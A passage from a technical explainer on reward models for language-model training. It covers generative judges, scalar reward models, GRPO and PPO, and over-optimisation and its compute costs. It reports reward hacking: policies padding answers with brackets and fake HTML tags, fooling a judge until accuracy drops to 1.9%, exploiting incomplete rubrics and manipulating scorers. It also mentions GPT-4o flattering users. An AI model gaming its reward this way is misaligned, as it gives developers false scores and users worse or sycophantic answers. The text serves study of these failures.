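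A pointwise judge avoids the problem because it scores each response separately, but it can give two responses the same score. The 70-billion-parameter pointwise J1 gave tied scores on 14% of the PPE Correctness pairs, and each tie counts as an error.

Sampling several judgements and averaging their scores breaks most ties. A judge samples its tokens at random, so it can write a different assessment each time. A pointwise judge might score two explanations of the moon landing 8 each on one try, but average 8.1 for one and 7.7 for the other over 32 judgements. Averaging 32 scores raised the 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge from 57.8 to 70.0 across the two PPE tests. Taking the most common of 32 verdicts raised the pairwise judge, which had no ties to break, only from 69.6 to 70.4.

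Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek designed their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, for repeated sampling. It reads any number of responses together, writes its own criteria and gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The team first fine-tuned it on judgements that had reached the right answer, then trained it with GRPO on known labels, much as in J1. To combine several judgements, they add up each response's scores. Each judgement can use different criteria, and the team shuffles the responses before each one so that order effects tend to cancel out.

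A small scalar reward model, trained to predict whether a written judgement is correct, filters the judge's output. From 32 judgements, the system keeps the 16 that this model scores highest and adds up only the scores given in those judgements.

A single randomly sampled judgement scored 67.9 on average across the team's benchmarks. Adding up 8 judgements raised this to 70.6, and adding up 32 raised it to 71.0, so most of the gain came from the first 8. With the supervisor, 32 judgements reached 72.8. A single judgement scored 69.9 when the judge always picked its most probable next token instead of sampling at random. Without the supervisor, 32 judgements beat that by only 1.1 points and required 32 times as much text.

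Repeated sampling also helps the judge more after reinforcement learning. The judge then gained 2.7 points from 8 judgements, compared with 1.5 after the fine-tuning stage alone. A scalar reward model can't use this method, because it gives the same response the same score every time.

### Judges compared with scalar reward models

Early judges trailed the best scalar models on RewardBench, the most widely used test at the time. GPT-4o scored 86.7, while a 27-billion-parameter scalar model from Skywork AI scored 94.1. But the scalar model didn't keep its lead on other tests. On PPE Preference, it agreed with human voters 56.6% of the time, compared with 67.1% for GPT-4o.

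The reward models in comparisons like this differ in size and training data as well as type, so a gap in their scores may not be due to type. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek made a fairer comparison by building both types on Gemma 2 with compatible training data. RMB in the table is another benchmark covering a range of skills.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RMB | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | Average |
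|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry | 81.7 | 57.9 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| Judge, one judgement | 86.0 | 69.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.9 |
| Judge, 32 judgements with supervisor | 90.4 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 72.8 |

With a single judgement, the judge and the scalar model have similar averages but differ widely on individual benchmarks. The judge scored 11 points higher on RMB, while the scalar model was better on the two PPE tests, predicting human votes and picking correct answers. The judge still scored lower on both PPE tests when it used 32 judgements and a supervisor.

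Writing out its reasoning didn't help the judge find correct answers, probably because a judge's reasoning is only useful if it can solve the problem or at least follow the solution. Stronger models do much better. J1 scored 72.9 on PPE Correctness, well above the scalar model's 66.7, although J1 is more than twice as large. In Malik and colleagues' published results for RewardBench 2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 89.8 on mathematics. The best scalar model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 77.6.

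That small scalar model nevertheless had the highest overall average, 84.1 to Gemini's 79.5. It led by 18 points on spotting off-topic responses and by 9 on safety. Two judges from the company Contextual AI, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, came next, scoring 80.5 and 82.1 respectively.

General models have improved since then. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones as judges on pairs from RewardBench 2. Versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all got more than 90% right. These figures aren't comparable with those from Malik and colleagues, because their questions mostly required choosing one response out of four. Lai and colleagues also didn't test scalar models.

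Their results on PPE Preference allow a rough comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human votes 69.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.2%, slightly more than the 68.3% for DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter scalar model. Gemini 3 Pro agreed only 62.7% of the time, seven points below its predecessor. Better reasoning evidently doesn't make a judge better at predicting what people like. A scalar model is still a sensible option for a developer who mainly wants to match the tastes of a particular group of users and can train it on their choices. A strong judge makes more sense when quality depends on correctness or when the criteria change from one prompt to the next.

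### Which recent models learned from judges

Two Chinese developers have described using judges to train their main models. One is Moonshot AI, which released Kimi K2 in 2025. Kimi K2 judged its own responses to open-ended requests, such as creative writing, by comparing them in pairs against several rubrics. Some rubrics covered general values, and people wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot also kept training the judge on problems with known answers so that its judgement would improve along with the policy.

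The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Moonshot extended the approach in its next model. Moonshot uses rule-based rewards for reasoning problems and agent tasks with checkable results. Judges add finer distinctions in chat, coding, search and the production of artefacts such as documents, assessing qualities such as helpfulness, the right level of detail, visual appeal and strict adherence to instructions. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't improve its score just by exploiting the quirks of one.

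DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It used rules and test cases for tasks that were easy to verify, and rubrics and a generative reward model for the rest. The policy itself served as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning trained it both to respond and to judge. DeepSeek reports that this produced robust scores from a small amount of human labelling, but its description of the method includes no measurements comparing it with a scalar model.

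The judge influenced the released DeepSeek-V4 only indirectly, because the reinforcement learning took place earlier, when DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding. DeepSeek then trained a single new model to match the specialists' token probabilities on responses that the new model wrote itself.

DeepSeek disclosed less about a later release. The post-training overview in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the same kind of distillation, and credits nearly all the gains to better data and training environments. It emphasises verifiable tasks but doesn't name any type of reward model, so it is unclear whether a judge scored the other tasks.

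### When the policy learns from its judge

A judge can favour responses written in its own style. Using one network as both policy and judge makes this harder to correct. If the network tends to write confident summaries with neat headings, and also gives them higher scores, training will reinforce the habit whether or not users like it. Averaging more judgements won't help, because it reduces random variation but not a preference that all the judgements share. Human comparisons could reveal the problem, but part of the appeal of this approach is that it needs fewer of them.

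Written reasons offer some protection because developers can read them and notice when a judge keeps rewarding the wrong things. But a judge can reach the correct verdict for a bad reason. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a judge correctly preferred a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation had gone badly, but the reason it gave was the reply's bulleted list. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

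Rubrics are vulnerable in a similar way. If a rubric for the moon prompt rewards familiar words and a vivid detail but has no item for accuracy, a story about astronauts meeting aliens would get full marks for including both. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* cites evidence that policies can exploit both incomplete rubrics and mistakes in the judge's verdicts, so a higher rubric score doesn't necessarily mean a better response.

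## Optimising the policy against the score, and over-optimisation

Scalar reward models, judges and rubrics all produce a score, which reinforcement learning uses in the same way regardless of its source. Training usually improves the policy's responses at first, but past some point they can get worse while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

### One training step

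The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A frozen copy of the starting policy, called the reference policy, computes how probable each response would have been before training, which shows how far the policy has drifted. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters:

change in parameters ∝ advantage × gradient of log π(response | prompt)

Here π(response | prompt) is the probability that the policy gives the response, and the gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning* describes the advantage as how good a response is relative to average. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage of zero leaves its probability unchanged.

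In the simplest case, the advantage is the score minus a baseline, which is the expected score for that prompt. Suppose the policy's responses to a prompt usually score 6, and one scores 5. Without a baseline, the update would make this below-average response more probable. Over a very large sample, the better responses would outweigh it, but a training step uses only a few responses per prompt, so subtracting a baseline makes the updates much less noisy.

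PPO gets its baseline from the value model, which learns during training to predict the final score from the text so far. It makes a prediction at every token, so PPO can give different parts of a response different advantages. If the predicted score for a moon explanation jumps after a clear opening sentence, the tokens in that sentence get higher advantages. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, say 20%, the token stops contributing to the update.

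GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses the mean score of a group of responses to the same prompt as its baseline. It subtracts this mean from each response's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The table shows this calculation for four responses to the moon prompt, using made-up scores with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.87.

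| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story in a child's words | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.37 |
| Simple, but lands on Mars | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| Accurate, but too technical | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.57 |
| Digression about telescopes | −0.9 | −1.1 | −1.26 |

Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. This step therefore makes the child's version more probable and the digression less probable, as intended. It also makes the Mars landing response more probable, because the reward model overrated it and nothing else in the calculation can correct the mistake.

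Dividing by the standard deviation can give a large advantage to a response that scored only slightly higher than the others. If the four scores were 0.21, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19, the best response would get an advantage of 1.41, slightly more than the child's version gets in the table, even though the difference in scores probably means nothing. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, but Lambert notes that this gives less weight to hard problems where only one or two responses in the group succeed. With or without the division, both the order and the spread of a reward model's scores affect training.

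DeepSeek sampled 64 responses to each mathematics question. After training, the policy's most common answer was right more often, but the chance that at least one of many sampled answers was right did not improve. *DeepSeekMath* concludes that reinforcement learning had mostly made the policy more likely to give correct responses that it could already write.

### The objective

Over many steps, training tries to maximise:

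average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The average is over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for drifting from the reference policy. OpenAI used a coefficient of 0.02 for InstructGPT, and DeepSeek used 0.04. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from each score, to avoid complicating the calculation of the advantages.

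The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give as:

π*(response | prompt) ∝ π_ref(response | prompt) × e^(score / β)

The best policy gives each response its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. If one response scores a point more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1, and by a factor of 7.4 when β is 0.5.

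This exponential is enough to produce over-optimisation. Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary response 90% of the time, a good one 9.9% of the time, and a bad one 0.1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the bad response a 3. The formula then gives these optimal policies:

| β | KL divergence | Good response | Bad response | Average score | True reward |
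|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 15% | 0.4% | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 23% | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 36% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 6.6 | 3% | 96% | 2.92 | −0.93 |

At first the bad response is too rare to matter, and the policy improves because the reward model correctly prefers the good response to the ordinary one. As the penalty gets weaker, the bad response becomes more common because its score is mistakenly high. The average score does not reveal this problem, because it rises all the way down the table. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes RLHF as the same kind of exponential tilting, and shows that it can amplify errors in a reward model that is out of line with true quality.

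Real runs stop well before they reach this optimum. With β at 0.02, raising a response's score by one point would multiply its relative probability there by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. The length of training therefore probably limits drift at least as much as the penalty does.

### Best-of-n sampling as milder optimisation

Best-of-n sampling also optimises against the score, but it can only choose among responses that the policy already generates. Its output therefore drifts slowly from the policy's as n increases, and a simple formula gives the size of the drift.

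Rank all possible responses by score, and let u be the share of the policy's probability that lies at or below a given response. For a single random response, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n, the density is n × u^(n−1). Responses at the very top therefore become n times as probable, and those near the bottom almost disappear. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density under best-of-n sampling, which works out as:

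KL = log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 16, log 16 is 2.773 and 15/16 is 0.938, so the KL divergence is about 1.84. It reaches about 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Each further unit of divergence requires nearly three times as many responses, so heavy over-optimisation takes a lot of computation.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a policy has just two possible responses, each with probability one half, best-of-n can at most pick the better one every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, even though the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when the n samples are very unlikely to include the same response twice, which is usually the case for a paragraph about the moon landing but not for a one-word answer.

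The reward model scores a best-of-n response above a single sample at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16. It is hard to get higher scores than best-of-n with the same drift from the original policy. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, in a suitable limit, best-of-n behaves like the optimal policy under a KL constraint.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward model

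Finding where true quality peaks requires measuring it at many points during training, which would take many human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The team held back 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

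They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the proxy and gold scores. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one.

The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

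best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

This β is a fitted number, unrelated to the penalty coefficient. α measures how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β measures how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gold score at the best-of-n peak is α²/(4β). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 and an n of about 1,400, and returns to zero at d = 5.

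A proof by Aouad and colleagues supports measuring drift by the square root of KL divergence. If response quality follows a bell curve, a policy with KL divergence K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations, even with a perfect reward model. For best-of-16, this limit is 1.92 standard deviations. The linear part of each law is also proportional to √K, and the β part is the gain lost to the proxy's errors.

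Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. For both methods, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the number of parameters grew. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted proxies of every size. This let the team predict the peak gold score for a given size of proxy. The team chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and the law then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

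More comparisons also helped, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting new data helped more than repeating the same data. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons left the validation loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 of random guessing, whereas one pass through 8,000 reduced it to 0.655.

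A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses than a smaller one and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, so this may not hold more widely.

Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score. A developer therefore can't apply a safe KL limit from one method to the other.

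One of their examples shows which answers a proxy with 12 million parameters favoured for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the highest proxy score was 0.90, for a description of a tornado with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was 0.95, for a pothole. The pothole's gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold reward model was wrong here as well.

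The main weakness of the method is that a gold reward model can only reveal where a proxy departs from its labels. It can't show whether the labels themselves reflect what people want, and a gap there can do as much harm. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o agree with users so readily that it encouraged one who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Lambert suggests that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when the preferences favour support and confidence over accuracy.

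### Four ways a good score stops meaning a good response

Goodhart's law is the adage that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues interpret their results using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of the law into four effects: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, choosing the highest-scoring response selects partly for quality and partly for noise that happened to raise the score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n sampling to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, the share of the gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided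 by the total variance. For example, if the noise has half as much variance as quality, a response that scores 3 points above average is on average only 2 points better. The response is still better than average, so this effect slows improvement without reversing it. Gao and colleagues link it to α.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far beyond the point where extra length helps. In other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts, OpenAI saw policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Gao and colleagues think this effect explains most of β, and so most of the fall in gold score.

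In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Careful legal arguments may share surface features, but adding those features doesn't make an argument correct. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features. That reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the surface-feature reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

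Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that manipulates its scorer, for example by adding a claim to its answer that an expert has already confirmed it. Gao and colleagues did not see this and thought their models were too weak for it, but they warned that their scaling laws might break down once models are capable enough. In practice, adversarial and extremal Goodhart can be hard to tell apart. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that raised its score from a language-model judge by filling its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags. This looks like manipulation, but the policy could easily have found it by ordinary trial and error, which would make it an extremal effect.

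Random error is harmless only if very large errors are rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning huge errors are not that rare, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score while being no better than the model it started from. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose a response with a starting probability of one in a billion gets a score of 1,000 by mistake. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds a full point to the average score but only about 0.013 to the KL divergence. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a general pattern in which optimisation stays useful when true quality has the heavier tail, and becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to that of true quality.

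The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed errors. Under their theory, loosening the KL penalty should then keep improving the policy. Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell anyway, which suggests that a reward model's errors cluster in particular kinds of response, consistent with extremal Goodhart.

### What later experiments confirm and add

The same rise and fall appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on medical questions with rubric rewards and tested them on a different set. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. In the science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Late in training, scores on the training questions averaged 98.0% in the medical run and 94.8% in the science run, so a developer watching only those scores would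 have missed the decline.

Aouad and colleagues supplied the law for data that Gao and colleagues had been unable to find. In their theory, which also accounts for drift, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Once the KL divergence exceeds about log M, more drift brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. They tested the predicted effect of data with best-of-n sampling and reweighted samples, but trained no policies by reinforcement learning.

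Khalaf and colleagues offer a way to choose n, based on a theorem they present that average true reward either moves in one direction as n increases or changes direction only once. If so, a developer can measure true reward on a sample of responses and search for the peak. The guarantee holds when true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. If true reward falls and then recovers at still higher scores, the average for best-of-n can also fall and recover as n increases. This happened with Gao and colleagues' riddle, although their averages over many prompts were much smoother.

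### KL penalties, early stopping and retraining

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did no more than early stopping would have. Runs with different penalties reached the same gold score at the same KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made them settle sooner. The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on training settings.

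Ackermann and colleagues found a clearer benefit. They trained small Qwen 2.5 policies with a variant of GRPO and tuned the strength of each method separately. In the table, the reward model rows give the percentage of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference response. The other rows give accuracy on school mathematics problems, where the reward came from either a language-model judge or an exact check of the answer.

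| Source of reward, policy size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Exact check, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
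| Exact check, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

All the reward model runs used early stopping, but those with a KL penalty still did better than those without. Without the penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to fool the judge, even though the judge could see the correct answer, and the policy's accuracy fell to 1.9%. With an exact check, the penalty did not help the larger policy and limited the smaller one's improvement. This fits current practice as Lambert describes it. Most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty, he writes, while several large projects that train on verifiable rewards have dropped it.

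Gradient regularisation, in the last column, replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits tend to be on narrow peaks in the score, where a small change to the response lowers it sharply. Penalising large gradients steers the policy towards broader peaks, where they expect the reward model to be more accurate. The method helped most when the reward model was weak. They acknowledge that the method could fail if the reward model is wrong over a broad region. A general preference for long answers might be such an error.

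A KL penalty discourages drift whether it is useful or harmful. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage a faulty score can do without repairing the score. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for instance, a reward model had learned to score responses highly if they contained apologies. A penalty would slow the spread of apologies but wouldn't remove the reward for them. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that how far a policy can usefully drift varies with the size of the model, so no single amount of drift is safe for all models.

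Early stopping needs a measure of quality other than the reward model's score, because that score keeps rising after actual quality has peaked. *EvalStop* (2026) stops a run when its results on separate evaluations get worse. In simulations, 98% of the runs it flagged were in fact over-optimising, and it cut wasted computation by 22%. It has not yet been tested on real training runs, and how well it works would also depend on how closely those evaluations track what users want.

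Retraining the reward model addresses its errors directly. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that repeatedly trains the reward model on new responses from the current policy, mixed with 10% older data, and then makes the current policy the new reference. Two rounds improved results, with most of the gain in the first. Gao and colleagues' law predicts that splitting the same total drift d over k rounds would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k, if α and β stay the same in each round. The gold score at the peak of a single round is β × d, so four rounds would more than double it. They did not test this prediction, and the formula must fail when the rounds become very short. New rounds also need new labels, and random error remains in every retrained reward model.

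## What reward models cost in large training runs

Each time developers retrain a reward model to keep up with the policy, they pay again for labels and computation. The reward model also takes up memory alongside the other networks throughout training, and it has to score every response the policy generates.

### Labels and rubrics

InstructGPT's labellers ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts. In *OpenRLHF*, an open-source system for running RLHF, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on about 200,000 preference samples from three public datasets, so they did not need to collect new labels.

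For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of responses for helpfulness. V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order. The team averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs whose two responses differed by more than 1 in average score, which left 66,000 pairs. It also balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. The team trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe.

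Prices are harder to find than counts, so the rates in this example are assumed. Suppose a labeller takes five minutes to compare two long responses and costs $30 an hour. Each comparison then costs $2.50, and 66,000 comparisons cost $165,000. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 140,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one of the chips that train language models), which would cost $280,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Human labels for a single reward model could therefore have cost more than half as much as the computing.

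Rubrics can replace human labels, but generating them takes compute. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a rubric for each prompt before training began. They also tried a large open model, which took about six hours on 16 GPUs to write rubrics for 1,865 test prompts. At that rate, rubrics for their 13,000 training prompts would take about 670 GPU-hours, roughly as many as they used to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. GPT-5 wrote rubrics for the test prompts in about 10 minutes on OpenAI's hardware. Developers can reuse rubrics from either model in later runs.

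### Memory for several models

PPO keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the value model and the reward model. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for running RLHF on many GPUs, explains why these networks need different amounts of memory. The reward model and the reference policy don't change during PPO, so GPUs store only their parameters. The policy and the value model are being trained, so GPUs also store a gradient for each parameter and the running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of each update.

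Sheng and colleagues trained their models with Adam, an algorithm that keeps two running averages per parameter. They stored each parameter in 2 bytes, and each gradient and running average in 4 bytes, so a model in training needs about 14 bytes per parameter. The table applies these figures to four models with 13 billion parameters each. It leaves out temporary working memory and the extra high-precision copy of the parameters that many systems keep.

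| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 14 | 182 GB |
| Value model | 14 | 182 GB |
| Reference policy | 2 | 26 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 26 GB |
| Total | 32 | 416 GB |

The reward model takes only 6% of this memory. GRPO has no value model, so it uses 234 GB in total, and the reward model takes 11% of that.

The reward model's share of the GPUs can be larger than its share of the memory. With four 13-billion-parameter models and 128 GPUs, Sheng and colleagues got the fastest training by giving 64 GPUs to the policy, 32 to the value model, and 16 each, an eighth of the total, to the reference policy and the reward model. Hu and colleagues also gave the reward model an eighth of their GPUs in tests with models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. But on clusters of 16 to 64 GPUs, Sheng and colleagues found it faster to put all four models on the same GPUs and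 run them in turn.

Under PPO, a large reward model often comes with a large value model, because developers commonly initialize the value model with the reward model's parameters. Sheng and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter policy with a reward model and a value model of 70 billion parameters each. At 2 bytes per parameter, the reward model needs 140 GB of memory, while the value model needs 980 GB at 14 bytes per parameter. On 128 GPUs, the fastest arrangement reserved 64 for the value model.

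Memory is a bigger obstacle for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The larger version of *DeepSeek-V4* has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token. A separate reward model of the same design would do relatively little computation per token, but storing its parameters at 2 bytes each would fill 40 80-GB GPUs. DeepSeek avoided storing a second network by using the policy as its own judge.

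### An estimate of the computation

A reward model's computation can be estimated from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in a response, T. For each token, a forward pass multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which takes about 2N operations, or 2NT for the whole response. Training also needs a backward pass to compute the gradients, which takes about twice as many operations, so a training pass takes about 6NT in total.

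The table uses these figures to illustrate the compute needed for one response of T tokens, in units of NT, assuming that every model has N parameters and each response is used for one training pass. It leaves out the prompt and the extra compute for attention (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another), which matters more in long texts. The judge reads the response and writes a judgement twice as long, so it processes 3T tokens.

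| Work | PPO, scalar | GRPO, scalar | GRPO, judge | GRPO, fixed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy writes the response | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Reference policy's probabilities | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Value model's predictions | 2 | – | – | – |
| Training the policy | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Training the value model | 6 | – | – | – |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 16 | 10 |
| Reward's share | 10% | 17% | 38% | 0% |

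A scalar reward model does the same amount of computation under PPO and GRPO, and its share is larger under GRPO only because the total is smaller. A reward model a tenth of the policy's size would account for 2% of the computation in a GRPO step.

Repeated judgements take much more compute. If the judge reads each response once and writes eight judgements of length 2T, computing the reward takes 34 of 44 units, or 77% of the step. With 32 judgements, it takes 93%. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek acknowledge that generative reward models are far less efficient than scalar ones of the same size, and say this hinders the large-scale use of generative models during reinforcement learning.

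The same method gives a rough estimate of the compute used to train the reward model. DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model in one pass over 66,000 pairs, or 132,000 responses, which comes to about 0.8 million NT. R1's second stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. With 512 responses per step, as in the first stage, that is about 870,000 responses and 10.4 million NT. If all the responses were equally long, training the reward model would add about 8% to the compute for that stage. The real figure was probably lower, because the policy generated long chains of reasoning and the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary.

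Retraining the reward model repeats this work. Five rounds, each with the same amount of new data, would add nearly 40% to the computation. If people labelled the data at the rates assumed earlier, the labels for those rounds would cost $825,000. Labelling may be the bigger obstacle, since it also takes time, and policy training pauses until it is done.

### Why the time looks different

Operation counts don't predict training time well. A policy writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory. Reading them takes longer than the arithmetic, so much of the GPU's computing power goes unused. A scalar reward model processes all the tokens of a finished response together, which uses the GPU far more efficiently.

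Hu and colleagues timed PPO on Llama 2 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The table compares their measurements with the PPO estimate above.

| Stage | Share of operations (estimate) | Share of time (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing responses | 10% | 47–61% |
| Reward and other forward passes | 30% | 5–21% |
| Training | 60% | 29–40% |

Copying the updated parameters to the system that generates responses took the little time that remained. The middle row includes the reference policy's work, so the reward model alone took even less time than that row shows. *RLHFSpec* (2025) also reports that generating responses takes more than 68.4% of the time in RLHF.

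Writing responses takes even longer when their lengths are uneven. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on 32 GPUs. The longest responses in a batch were 25 to 32 times as long as the median one, and GPUs that finished early sat idle until the last response was complete. The table shows how each step's time was divided.

| Task | Source of reward | Writing | Reward | Training |
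|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Rules | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Code | Running tests | 66% | 13% | 21% |
| Open-ended | 7-billion-parameter judge | 71% | 7% | 22% |

Running the code tests took a larger share of the time than running the judge. A verifiable reward saves developers from training and storing a reward model, but it can be slow to compute.

A slower judge can take up a much larger share of a training step. Weng and colleagues used a judge that checks each rubric item separately and then gives an overall score. A training step took 313 seconds with rule-based rewards and 563 seconds with the judge, which accounted for 247 of those seconds, or 44%. That is close to the estimate of 38%, but partly by coincidence, because this judge ran on its own 16 GPUs and made several judgements per response.

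### The scale of reinforcement learning in late 2026

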